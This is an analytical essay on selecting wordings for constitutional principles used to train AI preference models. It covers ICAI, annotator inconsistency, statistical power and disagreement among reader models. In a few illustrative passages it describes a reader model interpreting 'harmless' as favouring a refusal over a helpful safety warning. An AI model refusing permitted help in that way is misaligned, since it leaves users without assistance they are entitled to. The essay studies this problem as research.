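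Longer answers often contain more useful detail, so people probably weren't choosing excess for its own sake. The reader model seems to have treated "overly lengthy" as little more than "longer". It marked the principle as relevant to 97% of the Chatbot Arena pairs, and it's hard to believe that nearly every pair contained an overlong answer, though the test prompt's instruction to vote on every rule even when unsure must have contributed. The agreement figures for the lengthy and concise principles also add up to almost exactly 100% in all three datasets, as one would expect if the model treated them as a single question about length with opposite answers.

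The redundancy principle is close in meaning to the first principle, since both describe a response with more words than it needs. But it agrees with only 39.7% of the relevant Chatbot Arena labels, and its net score is about −135. Agreement can therefore distinguish two wordings that sound similar in meaning. However, the wording that scores higher is the one the model read loosely, because that reading happens to match what people chose.

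### How small a difference agreement can detect

Equivalent wordings usually differ much less than that. In the invented example of 1,000 preference pairs, two wordings gave different labels on 60. Suppose wording 1 matches the human label on 34 of those and wording 2 on 26. If neither wording were better, the count for wording 1 would behave like the number of heads in 60 fair coin tosses, with an average of 30 and a standard deviation of √60/2, or about 3.9. A count of 34 is about one standard deviation above that average, and 60 tosses would produce a split at least that uneven 37% of the time.

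Wording 1 would need a split of roughly 38 to 22, a lead of 1.6 percentage points in overall agreement, to reach significance at the usual 5% level. This calculation is a form of McNemar's test, which uses only the disputed pairs. If wording 1 really did win disputed pairs at a rate of 34 to 26, a developer would need about 440 of them for an 80% chance of detecting the advantage. At 60 disputed pairs per thousand, that would take more than 7,000 human labels for one choice between two wordings.

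The AlpacaEval test sets of 65 pairs were big enough to show a jump from 27% to 66%, but they would be almost useless for comparing paraphrases. At the same rate of disagreement, two paraphrases would differ on about four of the 65 pairs, and all four would favor the same paraphrase by chance one time in eight. The constitutions that ICAI wrote from the original AlpacaEval labels show how little such scores help in choosing a constitution. The one with the highest test score matched 47 of 65 labels, and its first principle asks for a response that "includes redundant information". The one with the lowest score matched 41 and begins with a "neutral and informative tone" and correct spelling. Most people would prefer the second, and a difference of six pairs out of 65 is too small to justify choosing the first instead.

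Overfitting is also a problem, since the best of many candidates may just have been lucky. Suppose all 400 candidate principles in the bias study matched the labels no better than a coin flip. The best would still be expected to reach nearly 55% agreement if each principle applied to all 1,000 pairs, and about 65% if each applied to only 100. The retest on 13,000 pairs guards against this kind of luck, which makes the 57.1% credible.

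The redundancy principle may have reached the top of that AlpacaEval constitution through such luck. GPT-4o-mini later applied a nearly identical wording to all 648 pairs. It found the principle relevant to 47 and matched the human label on 21 of those, slightly worse than chance. The drop could also be due to the use of a different model to apply the principle, or to the change from "includes" to "contains".

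A developer without thousands of spare labels can at least require stronger evidence as the number of candidates grows. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Suppose ten new wordings are each compared with an existing one, and each gives a different answer from it on 60 pairs. To replace the existing wording, a new one would have to match the human preference on about 41 of those 60 pairs. Few paraphrases are likely to do that, so the existing wording would usually stay.

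### Several constitutions for the same choices

Even unlimited data from one source might not single out a wording. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that a constitution that performs well is rarely unique, and that quite different ones may reproduce the same labels equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this kind of non-uniqueness the Rashomon effect. A principle's high score therefore doesn't show that the annotators used it, or anything like it, to make their choices.

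Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) give an example from the Community Alignment dataset in *What's in My Human Feedback?*. Responses that emphasized environmental sustainability had a predicted chance of winning 34 percentage points lower than that of other responses of the same length. About 75% of the annotators identified as center or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. After reading the examples, the researchers concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to what the users had asked.

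Two principles could therefore explain those choices: "Choose the response that says less about sustainability" and "Choose the response that keeps to the user's question". They would give much the same labels on this dataset, and held-out pairs from the same source wouldn't distinguish them. But they could give opposite labels on a question about making a house more energy-efficient. Telling them apart would require pairs in which the more relevant response says more about sustainability. Movva and colleagues point out more generally that a dataset can only measure preferences about traits on which its paired responses differ.

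A person can easily choose between those two principles by reading them, because their meanings clearly differ. If two equivalent wordings tie on agreement with human preferences, reading them gives no reason to prefer either. The developer can pick one at random, but still won't know how the two would differ on other kinds of data.

One response to this problem is to use reasons for each choice as well as the choice itself. *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) uses a structured debate between simulated personas to produce competing reasons for each label, then derives principles from them. On two benchmarks of creative preferences, this predicted people's choices better on average than earlier principle-based methods. Language models also preferred the resulting constitutions, though a model's approval is a poor reason for choosing one. The debate can suggest explanations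 that a single pass would miss, but the labels are still its only evidence about the annotators. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) adds reasons that annotators state themselves, which would at least be new evidence.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), which compares ICAI with a refined version called ICAI+, describes a different selection step, a greedy method that adds whichever principle most improves the whole list's accuracy on the training labels. A paraphrase of a principle already on the list is then added only if it helps predict labels that the list still gets wrong. This deals with redundancy, but the labels still guide which principles are chosen.

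### Why human choices are still worth using

Despite all this, human labels provide evidence from outside the text, which designers' judgment does not. Someone who writes "Choose the more harmless response" knows what it is supposed to mean and may never notice that a model applies it differently. In the invented example about cleaning products, that wording led the reader model to favor a refusal over a helpful safety warning. If people consistently preferred the warning in such cases, the model's choices under that wording would repeatedly disagree with the labels, giving the developer a reason to check how the model was interpreting it. Labels can reveal the problem even if some are wrong, as long as their errors don't coincide with the model's misreading.

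How much weight agreement deserves depends on the goal. If developers want a model that predicts what a given group will choose, agreement with that group's new choices is very nearly the goal itself. Findeis and colleagues wrote constitutions for two groups of PRISM participants born in different regions. One group seemed to want concise answers, while the other often wanted detail. The first group's constitution matched 77.2% of that group's labels but only 37.9% of the other's. They tested each constitution on the data that produced it, so its score for its own group is probably too high. Neither result is an error if the goal is to describe a group's taste. If the goal is harmlessness, agreement is only a proxy, and annotators might not choose the same way twice.

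ICAI also produces text that people can inspect, which a preference model trained on the same labels does not. One of the artificial rules was to prefer green to blue, yet the best-scoring constitution for that dataset has two principles that favor blue. It matched 29 of the 30 labels, so the labels for the color pairs probably ran opposite to the stated rule. The agreement score doesn't reveal this problem, but anyone who knows the intended rule can spot it by reading the principles. Findeis and colleagues recommend reading a constitution this way before using it, and removing principles that conflict with the user's values. This step brings back the designers' judgment, but they now have a specific list of principles to judge.

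### Choosing the wording without the preference labels

ICAI uses one score to measure both whether a sentence accurately describes a difference between responses and whether people like that difference. Movva and colleagues separate the two. They convert each response to an embedding, subtract one embedding from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained to reconstruct each difference from a few active features, here about four out of 32. Such features often correspond to something recognizable, such as refusing a request.

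Movva and colleagues then put each feature into words. GPT-5 looks at five pairs in which the feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses. It does this five times with different examples. GPT-5-mini applies each of the five candidate descriptions to 300 other pairs and records which response fits it better, if either does. The researchers choose the description whose results correlate most closely with the feature's values. They call this correlation "fidelity" and keep a feature only if the correlation remains significant after a Bonferroni correction.

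Human preferences are used only afterwards, in a regression that estimates how much each feature raises or lowers a response's chance of being preferred, with length held constant. Reversing every preference label would reverse those estimates but leave all the descriptions unchanged. The choice of wording therefore has something close to a ground truth, because the feature's values don't depend on how anyone phrases it. However, a description can match a feature perfectly even if nobody should want that feature. A developer who starts with a word like "harmless" would also need to find a feature that corresponds to it, and there may not be one.

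The method seems better than ICAI at finding what annotators reward. Movva and colleagues took each method's top ten features on each of five datasets, and 43 of their 50 significantly predicted the labels, against 28 of ICAI's 50. In LMArena, the current name for Chatbot Arena, the strongest effect was that refusing a user's request lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points. ICAI's features tended to be broader, and none of them captured this effect. In Anthropic's 2022 data, however, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered the predicted chance of winning by 14 points. A developer who chose a wording about refusals by agreement could easily get opposite answers from these two datasets.

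Movva and colleagues found that in the LMArena pairs with the strongest refusal feature, the losing responses had often been right to refuse, while the winners contained unsafe material. They reversed the labels on 1,000 such pairs and trained a preference model on the corrected data. Every reversal would count as an error if measured by agreement with the original votes, yet the model's accuracy on the safety part of a separate benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no loss in overall performance. Guessing would give 25% on the safety part.

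## Two annotation datasets: whether human labels can serve as the standard

Movva and colleagues could correct those 1,000 labels because anyone who read the responses could see the mistake. A label is harder to correct if the annotator had no settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often have none in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If they are right, a developer who chooses a wording by its agreement with human labels may be fitting it to answers that the same people wouldn't give again.

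### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers by how much they reveal about the annotators' values. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no opinion but answers anyway, perhaps to be cooperative. The idea goes back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people often gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. In PRISM, one annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

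A constructed preference is a judgment that someone forms on the spot from whatever stands out. When a chatbot declined to say whether Kanye West was a good role model, one annotator scored its answer 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Either score is defensible, since the answer was balanced but also evasive. A measurement artifact reflects a fault in the task or in how someone carried it out. One example is a score of 91 for a reply that merely repeated the user's words. A genuine preference is a real attitude, which should persist over time and across wordings and fit the person's related views.

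One answer can't show which kind it is. Ghafouri and colleagues write an answer as *r*ₐ(*x*, *c*), where *a* is the annotator, *x* the item and *c* the conditions, including the time, the order of the options and the wording of the instructions. Most datasets record each answer under a single *c*. The proposed checks vary *c*, or compare related items or different groups of people:

| Check | What the researcher compares | What a failure suggests | Data that Ghafouri and colleagues used |
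|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The same item on two occasions | Non-attitude | PRISM |
| Framing | Two wordings of the same request | Constructed preference | PluriHarms |
| Order | The same two responses in both orders | Hurried or careless answers | None |
| Related items | Different items about one value | No coherent position | PluriHarms |
| Groups | How different populations read a term | No shared meaning | None |

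Group differences need their own check because a person can consistently apply the wrong meaning. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass the other checks, as will someone who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Researchers can interview annotators, or look for questions that people from different groups answer differently even when they are alike on the quality being measured.

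### Repeated greetings and reactor questions

Ghafouri and colleagues searched the PRISM dataset for near-identical items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 136 cases, and in 44 of them the prompt, response and model were all the same. They read these 44 and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

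These proportions cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show how many PRISM labels are non-attitudes. Eighteen of the 44 cases were greetings, thanks or similar messages, and only four concerned contested values. The researchers classified cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, which helps explain why every greeting was classed as a non-attitude. They report an inconsistency rate for PRISM of 19.9% of comparisons in the main text and 54.9% in an appendix with the same cutoffs, and they don't explain the difference.

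*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to principles about harm. In it, 100 people used their own values to rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared how the same person rated the two prompts in each of seven similar pairs, which gave 673 comparisons. For the three pairs that one researcher judged equivalent, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. In the most extreme case, two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems got 100 and 0 from the same person.

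The two reactor prompts may not be equivalent, though. One asks how to raise reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms", and the other asks how to maximize power while suppressing automatic shutdown. Annotators rated the first about 15 points higher on average, so many may have noticed a difference that the researcher didn't think important. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original prompt, keeping the topic fixed but increasing the harm. If both reactor prompts came from the same original, as seems likely, the model wrote them to differ in harm.

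The broader finding that 35.7% of the PluriHarms comparisons were inconsistent has a similar problem. It counts every gap of at least 15 points as inconsistent, even for the four pairs in which the researcher expected one prompt to get a higher rating. About 106 of the 240 comparisons counted as inconsistent were gaps in the expected direction. If these were counted as consistent, the rate would be about 20%.

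Both analyses also use ratings of single items, but agreement depends on choices between two responses. An annotator in a harsh mood might score both responses 30 points lower and still prefer the same one. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that language models were steadier when choosing than when rating, and the same may be true of people.

### Where the 18.6% and the 13.2 points come from

Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking claim is that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points. Their appendix supports something weaker. For this analysis they grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for every annotator and every theme in which that person had rated at least five prompts:

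inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme ÷ variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings

This ratio compares a person's ratings of different prompts, not repeated ratings of the same prompt. Suppose two annotators rate five prompts about self-harm. One thinks an assistant should avoid the subject and gives 90, 92, 95, 98 and 100. The other distinguishes a scholarly question from a request for instructions and gives 10, 30, 60, 80 and 95. The variances are about 14 and 980. If random sets of either person's ratings have a variance of 1,000, the first annotator's ratio is 0.01 and the second's is 0.98. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, but the second annotator may have been reading more carefully.

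The filter split the annotators at the median, so it set aside about half of them rather than a few unreliable ones. The more consistent half gave ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher than the other half's. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points, half the gap.

To count flipped classifications, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing from the more consistent half changed the result for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing from the less consistent half changed it for 11. Ghafouri and colleagues don't show how they reached 18.6%, but they may have added the two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. If they did, filtering out the less consistent half accounts for only the 11.3%. The rate would probably be lower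 still in ordinary data, because Li and colleagues aimed to take 64% of their prompts from the middle three of the 11 harm levels.

### From the principle's wording to the annotators' instructions

Even the weaker result is a problem for selection by agreement, because it means that the choice of annotators can shift the standard in a particular direction. The wording of their instructions may do the same. In the invented example of 1,000 preference pairs, wording 1 matched 35 of the 60 disputed labels and wording 2 matched 25. If a differently worded instruction led annotators to reverse six of those 35 labels, or 0.6% of all the labels, wording 2 would win by 31 to 29.

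The developer would then have to choose a wording for the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend using framing pairs, two versions of a question that differ in wording but not in substance, as a diagnostic. One of their examples of a valid pair is "Rate the harmfulness of this prompt" and "How dangerous is this prompt?", although they note that the two words may have different associations. Most people would call a cruel insult harmful, but fewer would call it dangerous. If the developer tried to choose between these questions by agreement, they would need another set of human labels, and those annotators would need instructions too, so each choice of wording would rely on an earlier one.

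There isn't much direct evidence on how strongly instructions affect labels. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare two short stretches of a driving game, and changed only the question. The new questions moved people's choices toward the rule the researchers had in mind, such as favoring better decisions over a higher score so far. The effect was significant only for some rules and settings, and judging a driving game is very different from judging a chatbot's answers. Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, with one version of a question asking how much they "like" an answer and another how much they "prefer" it, but they report no separate result for that change. Anthropic's revised instruction about evasive answers is a more realistic case, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction.

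Ghafouri and colleagues extend the argument to the principles themselves. They consider "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" logically equivalent, but suggest in an appendix that people might endorse them at different rates. They propose this test but didn't run it. The result would be hard to interpret, because an assistant that lies to a landlord on a tenant's behalf is dishonest but deceives no user. A difference in endorsement might reflect that difference in content. A framing pair can expose unstable opinions only if its two versions are equivalent, so somebody has to judge whether they are first.

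A developer can find out whether the regress affects a particular choice. Annotators could label the 60 disputed pairs again under five different instructions. That takes 300 labels, or $150 at the 50 cents per label that Ghafouri and colleagues assume in their cost estimates. If wording 1 wins every time, the choice doesn't depend on which of the five instructions is used. If the winner changes, the developer has to decide what the annotators should be judging, and agreement among annotators can't settle that.

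### Labels on close calls

People's labels are probably least stable on close calls, which is also where equivalent wordings are most likely to give different results. Human labels would then be least reliable on the pairs needed to choose between two wordings. None of these studies tests this inference directly.

There is reasonable evidence that people judge less consistently when a choice is controversial or close. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same participants which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In one of their two studies, participants stuck to their usual choice at least 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the answer, but only 86% to 88% of the time in controversial cases, which is still far from random. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is closer to AI training.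 Ten people compared the same pairs of responses again after three days, and their "slightly better" choices were inconsistent enough that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test models.

The PluriHarms pairs suggest the same thing, though there are only three of them. For two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, 5% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart, compared with 22% for two questions about finding security flaws in software, whose ratings averaged close to 50. But the figure was also high (24%) for the reactor prompts, which people generally considered harmful, so closeness to the middle of the scale doesn't fully explain the differences.

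A direct test would use some pairs that a reader model labels differently under two equivalent wordings and some that it labels the same. The same annotators would judge every pair twice, a week or two apart. If they changed their choices more often on the pairs the model labeled differently, the inference would be right.

### Noisy labels and consistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons involve clear differences in quality and that people probably have stable preferences about those. Labels on these easy pairs can still show that the reader model has badly misread a wording. They help much less with choosing between two good paraphrases, because the model would judge the easy pairs correctly with either one.

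Noisy labels can still carry information about the close pairs. Suppose wording 1 is right on a share *q* of the disputed pairs, and annotators give the wrong label at random with probability *e*. The share of disputed labels that wording 1 matches is then, on average,

½ + (*q* − ½)(1 − 2*e*)

With *q* = 0.6 and *e* = 0.2, this comes to 0.56. The better wording still tends to win, but detecting its lead with 80% probability now takes about 540 disputed pairs instead of 190. This only works if the errors don't favor either wording. They would favor wording 2 if both it and the annotators rewarded evasive answers.

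It also matters which labels are wrong. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained preference models on Anthropic's 2022 data after reversing some of the labels. Reversing 10% at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed what the models had learned, while reversing them on the clearest 30% left it largely intact. Annotators may not catch such errors. In another experiment, Wu asked 50 people to choose between responses and then justify their choices, but on some trials showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps. People may still have chosen carefully and then trusted what they saw on the screen, so this doesn't show that their original choices were arbitrary.

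A developer could keep only the labels of consistent annotators, but that is itself a choice of standard. In PluriHarms it would favor people who rate more content as harmful, and probably the stricter of two wordings. Consistency also doesn't show whether an annotator used the scale in the right direction. If every rating *r* became 100 − *r*, all the gaps and variances would stay the same, so someone who used the scale backwards would look just as reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that an annotator can be consistent without judging what the researchers intended, and they leave open whether filtering would improve a trained preference model. Li and colleagues, who collected the PluriHarms ratings, treat disagreement between annotators as information about their values. They found, for example, that people with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher harm ratings.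 Those people may be oversensitive, or they may know more about the harm than the other annotators.

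## One constitution read by several models

Agreement compares people's choices with a reader model's, so a wording's score depends on the model as well as the annotators. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, by Eleanor Clifford, Michael Amir and colleagues, measures how much the labels change when a different model or rule applies the same principles. It starts from ICAI, Findeis and colleagues' method for deriving principles from human preferences.

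### Three roles and four measures

Clifford and colleagues split the work into three roles. The discoverer is a language model that reads labeled preference pairs and proposes principles. The annotator, also a language model, applies each principle to each pair and votes "A", "B" or "not applicable". The executor produces the final label for each pair. It can be a language model that reads the whole constitution and picks a response, or a fixed rule for combining the annotator's votes.

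A principle's coverage is the share of pairs on which the annotator votes A or B. Its accuracy is the share of those covered pairs on which the vote matches the human label. For a whole constitution, reconstruction accuracy is the share of all pairs on which the executor's label matches the human label. Inter-executor agreement is the share of all pairs on which two executors give the same label, whether or not it matches the human label.

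Here is an invented example with five pairs and three principles. Majority vote counts the annotator's votes, while priority vote follows the most accurate principle that applies.

| Pair | Human label | "explains the risks" | "is shorter" | "is more polite" | Majority vote | Priority vote | Model as executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | – | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | B | A | B | B | B | B |
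| 3 | A | A | B | B | B | A | A |
| 4 | B | – | B | – | B | B | A |
| 5 | B | A | B | B | B | A | B |

The principle about risks covers four of the five pairs and matches the human label on three of those four, so its coverage is 80% and its accuracy is 75%. All three executors have a reconstruction accuracy of 80%, but each gets a different pair wrong, so any two agree on only three of the five pairs. On pair 4, the model picks A although the only principle that applies favors B, so its choice must rest on something that isn't in the constitution.

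### The same principles, different labels

Clifford and colleagues used three datasets of human preferences (AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena) and six language models, ranging from GPT-4o to the small GPT-5.4-nano. For each of the 18 combinations of dataset and model, they built a constitution of 30 principles from training pairs and tested it on 128 or 400 new pairs. They did this with both the original ICAI method and a refined version called ICAI+. The table gives average reconstruction accuracy.

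| Executor | ICAI, training | ICAI, test | ICAI+, training | ICAI+, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 66.4% | 64.5% | 67.2% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 69.5% | 60.7% | 70.2% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 65.2% | 60.1% | 67.6% | 62.5% |
| Decision tree | 63.2% | 58.0% | 67.2% | 62.3% |
| Many trees combined | 68.8% | 61.3% | 70.4% | 64.6% |

With the original principles, the language model and the majority vote gave the same label on 73.4% of test pairs. They would differ on 266 out of 1,000 pairs, and the accuracy figures imply that the model matches the human label on about 152 of those and the majority vote on 114. With ICAI+, agreement rose to 78.4% and their accuracies were within a point of each other, but they still differed on more than a fifth of the pairs. A developer who looked only at accuracy would think it hardly mattered which executor produced the training labels.

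The majority vote's accuracy fell from 69.5% on training pairs to 60.7% on test pairs, a clear case of overfitting. Greedy selection had fitted each constitution to the majority vote on the training labels. Many candidate principles were also very narrow. For DeepSeek v3.1 on AlpacaEval, the median principle in the constitution applied to only 0.4% of the training pairs, or about two out of 520, and the median accuracy was 100%, which is easy to reach by luck on two pairs. The model's accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, perhaps because it could ignore principles that didn't help.

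The rule for combining principles also affects how much any one wording matters. Rewording a single principle changes a majority vote only when the other votes are nearly tied, but rewording the top principle in a priority vote can change every label it covers. A decision tree, which checks one principle at a time, tends to behave like a priority vote because it needs far more endpoints to reproduce a majority vote. Clifford and colleagues prove that reproducing a majority vote of *d* principles exactly takes at least 2^((*d*−1)/2) endpoints, for odd *d*. With 29 principles, that is 16,384 endpoints, compared with 59 for a priority vote.

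### How ICAI+ rewrites a principle

ICAI+ tests each candidate principle on a sample of up to 100 labeled training pairs. It drops candidates that rarely apply and, in most runs, those with accuracy below 55%. If accuracy is between 55% and 65%, the discoverer gets some pairs where the principle gave the wrong answer and some where it gave the right one. It must then write a new version that corrects the wrong answers and keeps the right ones. ICAI+ tests this version as a new candidate.

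Suppose "Select the response that gives more detail" matches 12 of the 20 human labels to which it applies. In several of the failures the user had asked for a short answer, so the discoverer adds "unless the user asks for brevity". The exception looks like an improvement, but it means the two versions aren't equivalent wordings. One of the real refined principles similarly favors concrete specifics "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". ICAI+ mostly improves the fit to the labels by changing what the principles mean.

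According to the discoverer's refinement prompt, the principle "frequently disagrees with ground truth annotations". These annotations are the human choices in the three datasets, so the discoverer rewrites the principle to match those choices. If annotators had preferred evasive answers to medical questions, the failures would include helpful answers, and the discoverer might add "unless the question is medical, in which case select the response that declines", which would count as a successful correction. Reversing every label would swap the failures and successes, so the same procedure would search for exceptions in the opposite direction.

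Luck also affects the filtering. In these experiments, ICAI+ could drop a principle for low accuracy once the principle had five applicable votes. A principle that is right 65% of the time in the long run will match two or fewer of its first five labels about 24% of the time. ICAI+ probably drops some good wordings this way, although the discoverer may propose something similar later.

### How much of the score belongs to the reader model

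The researchers also had all six models apply the same 60 principles from each method. When two models both considered an original ICAI principle applicable, they favored the same response 72.2% of the time. The figure for ICAI+ principles was 73.0%, which is not a significant improvement. (The paper's list of contributions gives 73.0% for the original principles, but its tables give that figure for ICAI+.) When a single model applied the original principles repeatedly, it agreed with itself 80.5% of the time.

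Two models voted differently 27.8% of the time, but one model differed from its own earlier vote 19.5% of the time, even at the setting meant to minimize randomness. That leaves only about eight points for differences between models. Clifford and colleagues conclude that a substantial portion of the disagreement reflects real differences in how models interpret the text, but these results support a smaller claim. Much of the eight-point difference comes from GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six, which agreed with the others about 66% of the time on the original principles. The other five agreed with each other about 75% of the time, and DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o agreed 79.9% of the time, almost as often as one model agreed with itself.

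Still, eight points is more than the usual gap between two good paraphrases. In the invented example of 1,000 preference pairs, wording 1 beat wording 2 by one percentage point. A second reader model could easily reverse that result, even with the same wordings and human labels. The score therefore depends on both the wording and the reader model, and a developer who changes the model has to run the comparison again. C3AI, which chooses principles by the correlations among them, also used a single reader model, so the same caution applies.

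Vague wordings benefit most from the preferences of the model that reads them. Clifford and colleagues point out that a language model acting as executor can use its own preferences to fill in missing criteria and settle conflicts. Suppose a model's preferences match 70% of the human labels. "Choose the better response" will then score about 70%, because it leaves the model free to follow those preferences. "Choose the response with fewer factual errors" may score only 62%, since people sometimes prefer a charming answer with a mistake in it. Choosing the wording that best agrees with the labels would therefore select the first one, even though it gives the model almost no guidance.

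Even the votes on single principles may partly reflect the model's own preferences. The annotator's prompt instructs a model in doubt to choose the sample that "fits better overall", which could let those preferences decide the vote. The paper reports no run in which the executor received no constitution, so nobody can tell how much of a vague wording's high score comes from the wording and how much from the model's preferences.

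### Preferring wordings that several models read alike

One remedy is to try each wording on several reader models and keep the one they apply most similarly. If a wording leaves a lot open to interpretation, different models should apply it differently. Agreement across models also helps a developer who expects to replace the reader model with a newer one, or who wants outsiders to be able to predict behavior from the text. But if one fixed model will do all the labeling, only that model's interpretation affects the training data.

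This problem affects long documents as well as short principles. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three models the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's rules for how its assistants should behave, and asked whether each of 5,000 responses complied. Pairs of models agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of the responses. Claude 4 Sonnet objected when an assistant helped a parent plan a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, while OpenAI's o3 saw no problem because the curriculum contained nothing false. But o3 was stricter than Claude about an answer on how banks assess loans, because it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice. The researchers had generated the requests to force a choice between two values, so agreement on ordinary requests is probably higher.

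*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes closest to using stability to select wordings. In it, He, Nadeem and colleagues turned 56 of Anthropic's 2023 principles into rules for a single response and had five models judge whether real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. That sounds like more disagreement than it is, because a conversation counts if just one of the five models dissents. If each model departed from the usual reading 13% of the time, independently of the others, about half of the conversations would have a dissenter even though any two models would agree 77% of the time.

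They then rewrote five rules to reduce disagreement, without using any human labels about which judgments were right. For this they used one model, which they prompted to read each rule in 12 ways adapted from legal interpretation, such as narrowly or broadly. They measured disagreement by entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of readings that reach each verdict. An even split between two verdicts gives 1, a split of 11 to 1 gives about 0.41, and unanimity gives 0. In the simpler of their two methods, another model proposed ten revisions per round and the program kept the one with the lowest average entropy.

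Small changes in wording had large effects on entropy. The rule "Your response must minimize long-term risks for humanity" had an average entropy of 0.337 on 5,000 new conversations. Changing the requirement to "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity" lowered the average to 0.016. Seven people compared the old and new rules, and most saw no substantial change in meaning in the revisions that He and colleagues selected.

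One of those revisions shows how a rule can become more stable by requiring less. The original rule required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, while the revision required only that it not "promote or condone" them. Entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. If a user asks for a cake recipe, a literal reader might say the recipe breaks the original rule because it doesn't oppose torture, while a more sensible reader would say the rule is irrelevant. Both would agree that the recipe doesn't promote torture. The revision usefully settles that dispute, but it also removes the duty to speak against torture when a user defends it. He and colleagues recognize that revisions can shift meaning in this way, and that consistency "does not guarantee alignment with the rulemaker's intent". A rule that every response satisfies would have an entropy of zero and no effect on training.

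This procedure never uses the human labels, so reversing them would not change its choices. It can find a wording that models read in the same way, but it cannot check whether that reading is correct.

### Models that share a mistake

Several models may agree on how to apply a wording because they all learned the same misreading of it. Suppose a developer tests two wordings on the question about mixing cleaning products, this time with six models. Under "Choose the more harmless response", all six pick the refusal, because they learned in training to associate "harmless" with refusing. Under "Choose the response that would do less harm", four pick the helpful warning and two pick the refusal. A developer selecting for stability would choose the first wording, although most people would say the second produces better labels.

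There is good evidence that models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with known answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, versus a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. This is better evidence than a comparison with human preferences, because most of these questions have answers that don't depend on taste.

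Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models on preference pairs, which are closer to the labels in Constitutional AI. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, they carry about as much statistical information as this number of independent judges:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

The errors of ten judges built from small open-weight models had a correlation of 0.21, so their votes were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were far more accurate than the small models, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56 on a general benchmark and 0.60 on a set of safety comparisons. Together, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly reports that the votes of a nine-judge panel were equivalent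 to 2.2 independent ones, and that all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items.

These correlations may partly reflect bad labels, since an "error" on a preference pair is any disagreement with the recorded answer. Suppose three good judges each make independent mistakes on 5% of pairs, and the recorded answer is wrong on a random 4%. All three will usually disagree with the record on those 4%, which alone would produce a correlation of about 0.40. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random hardly changed their result, but they report this check for the ten open-weight judges, which already had much higher error rates. This is weak evidence about highly accurate models, whose few apparent errors could include many mistakes in the benchmark. So when models unanimously reject a human label, the developer can't tell from the votes alone whether the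 models share an error or the label is wrong.

There is less evidence about errors caused specifically by wording. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes five cases in which all five judges gave a text the top coherence score, defined in the rubric as "Fully clear and internally consistent throughout", while the human label was one level lower. The absolute wording may have caused these errors, but the study didn't test this by rewording the scale, and five cases is very few.

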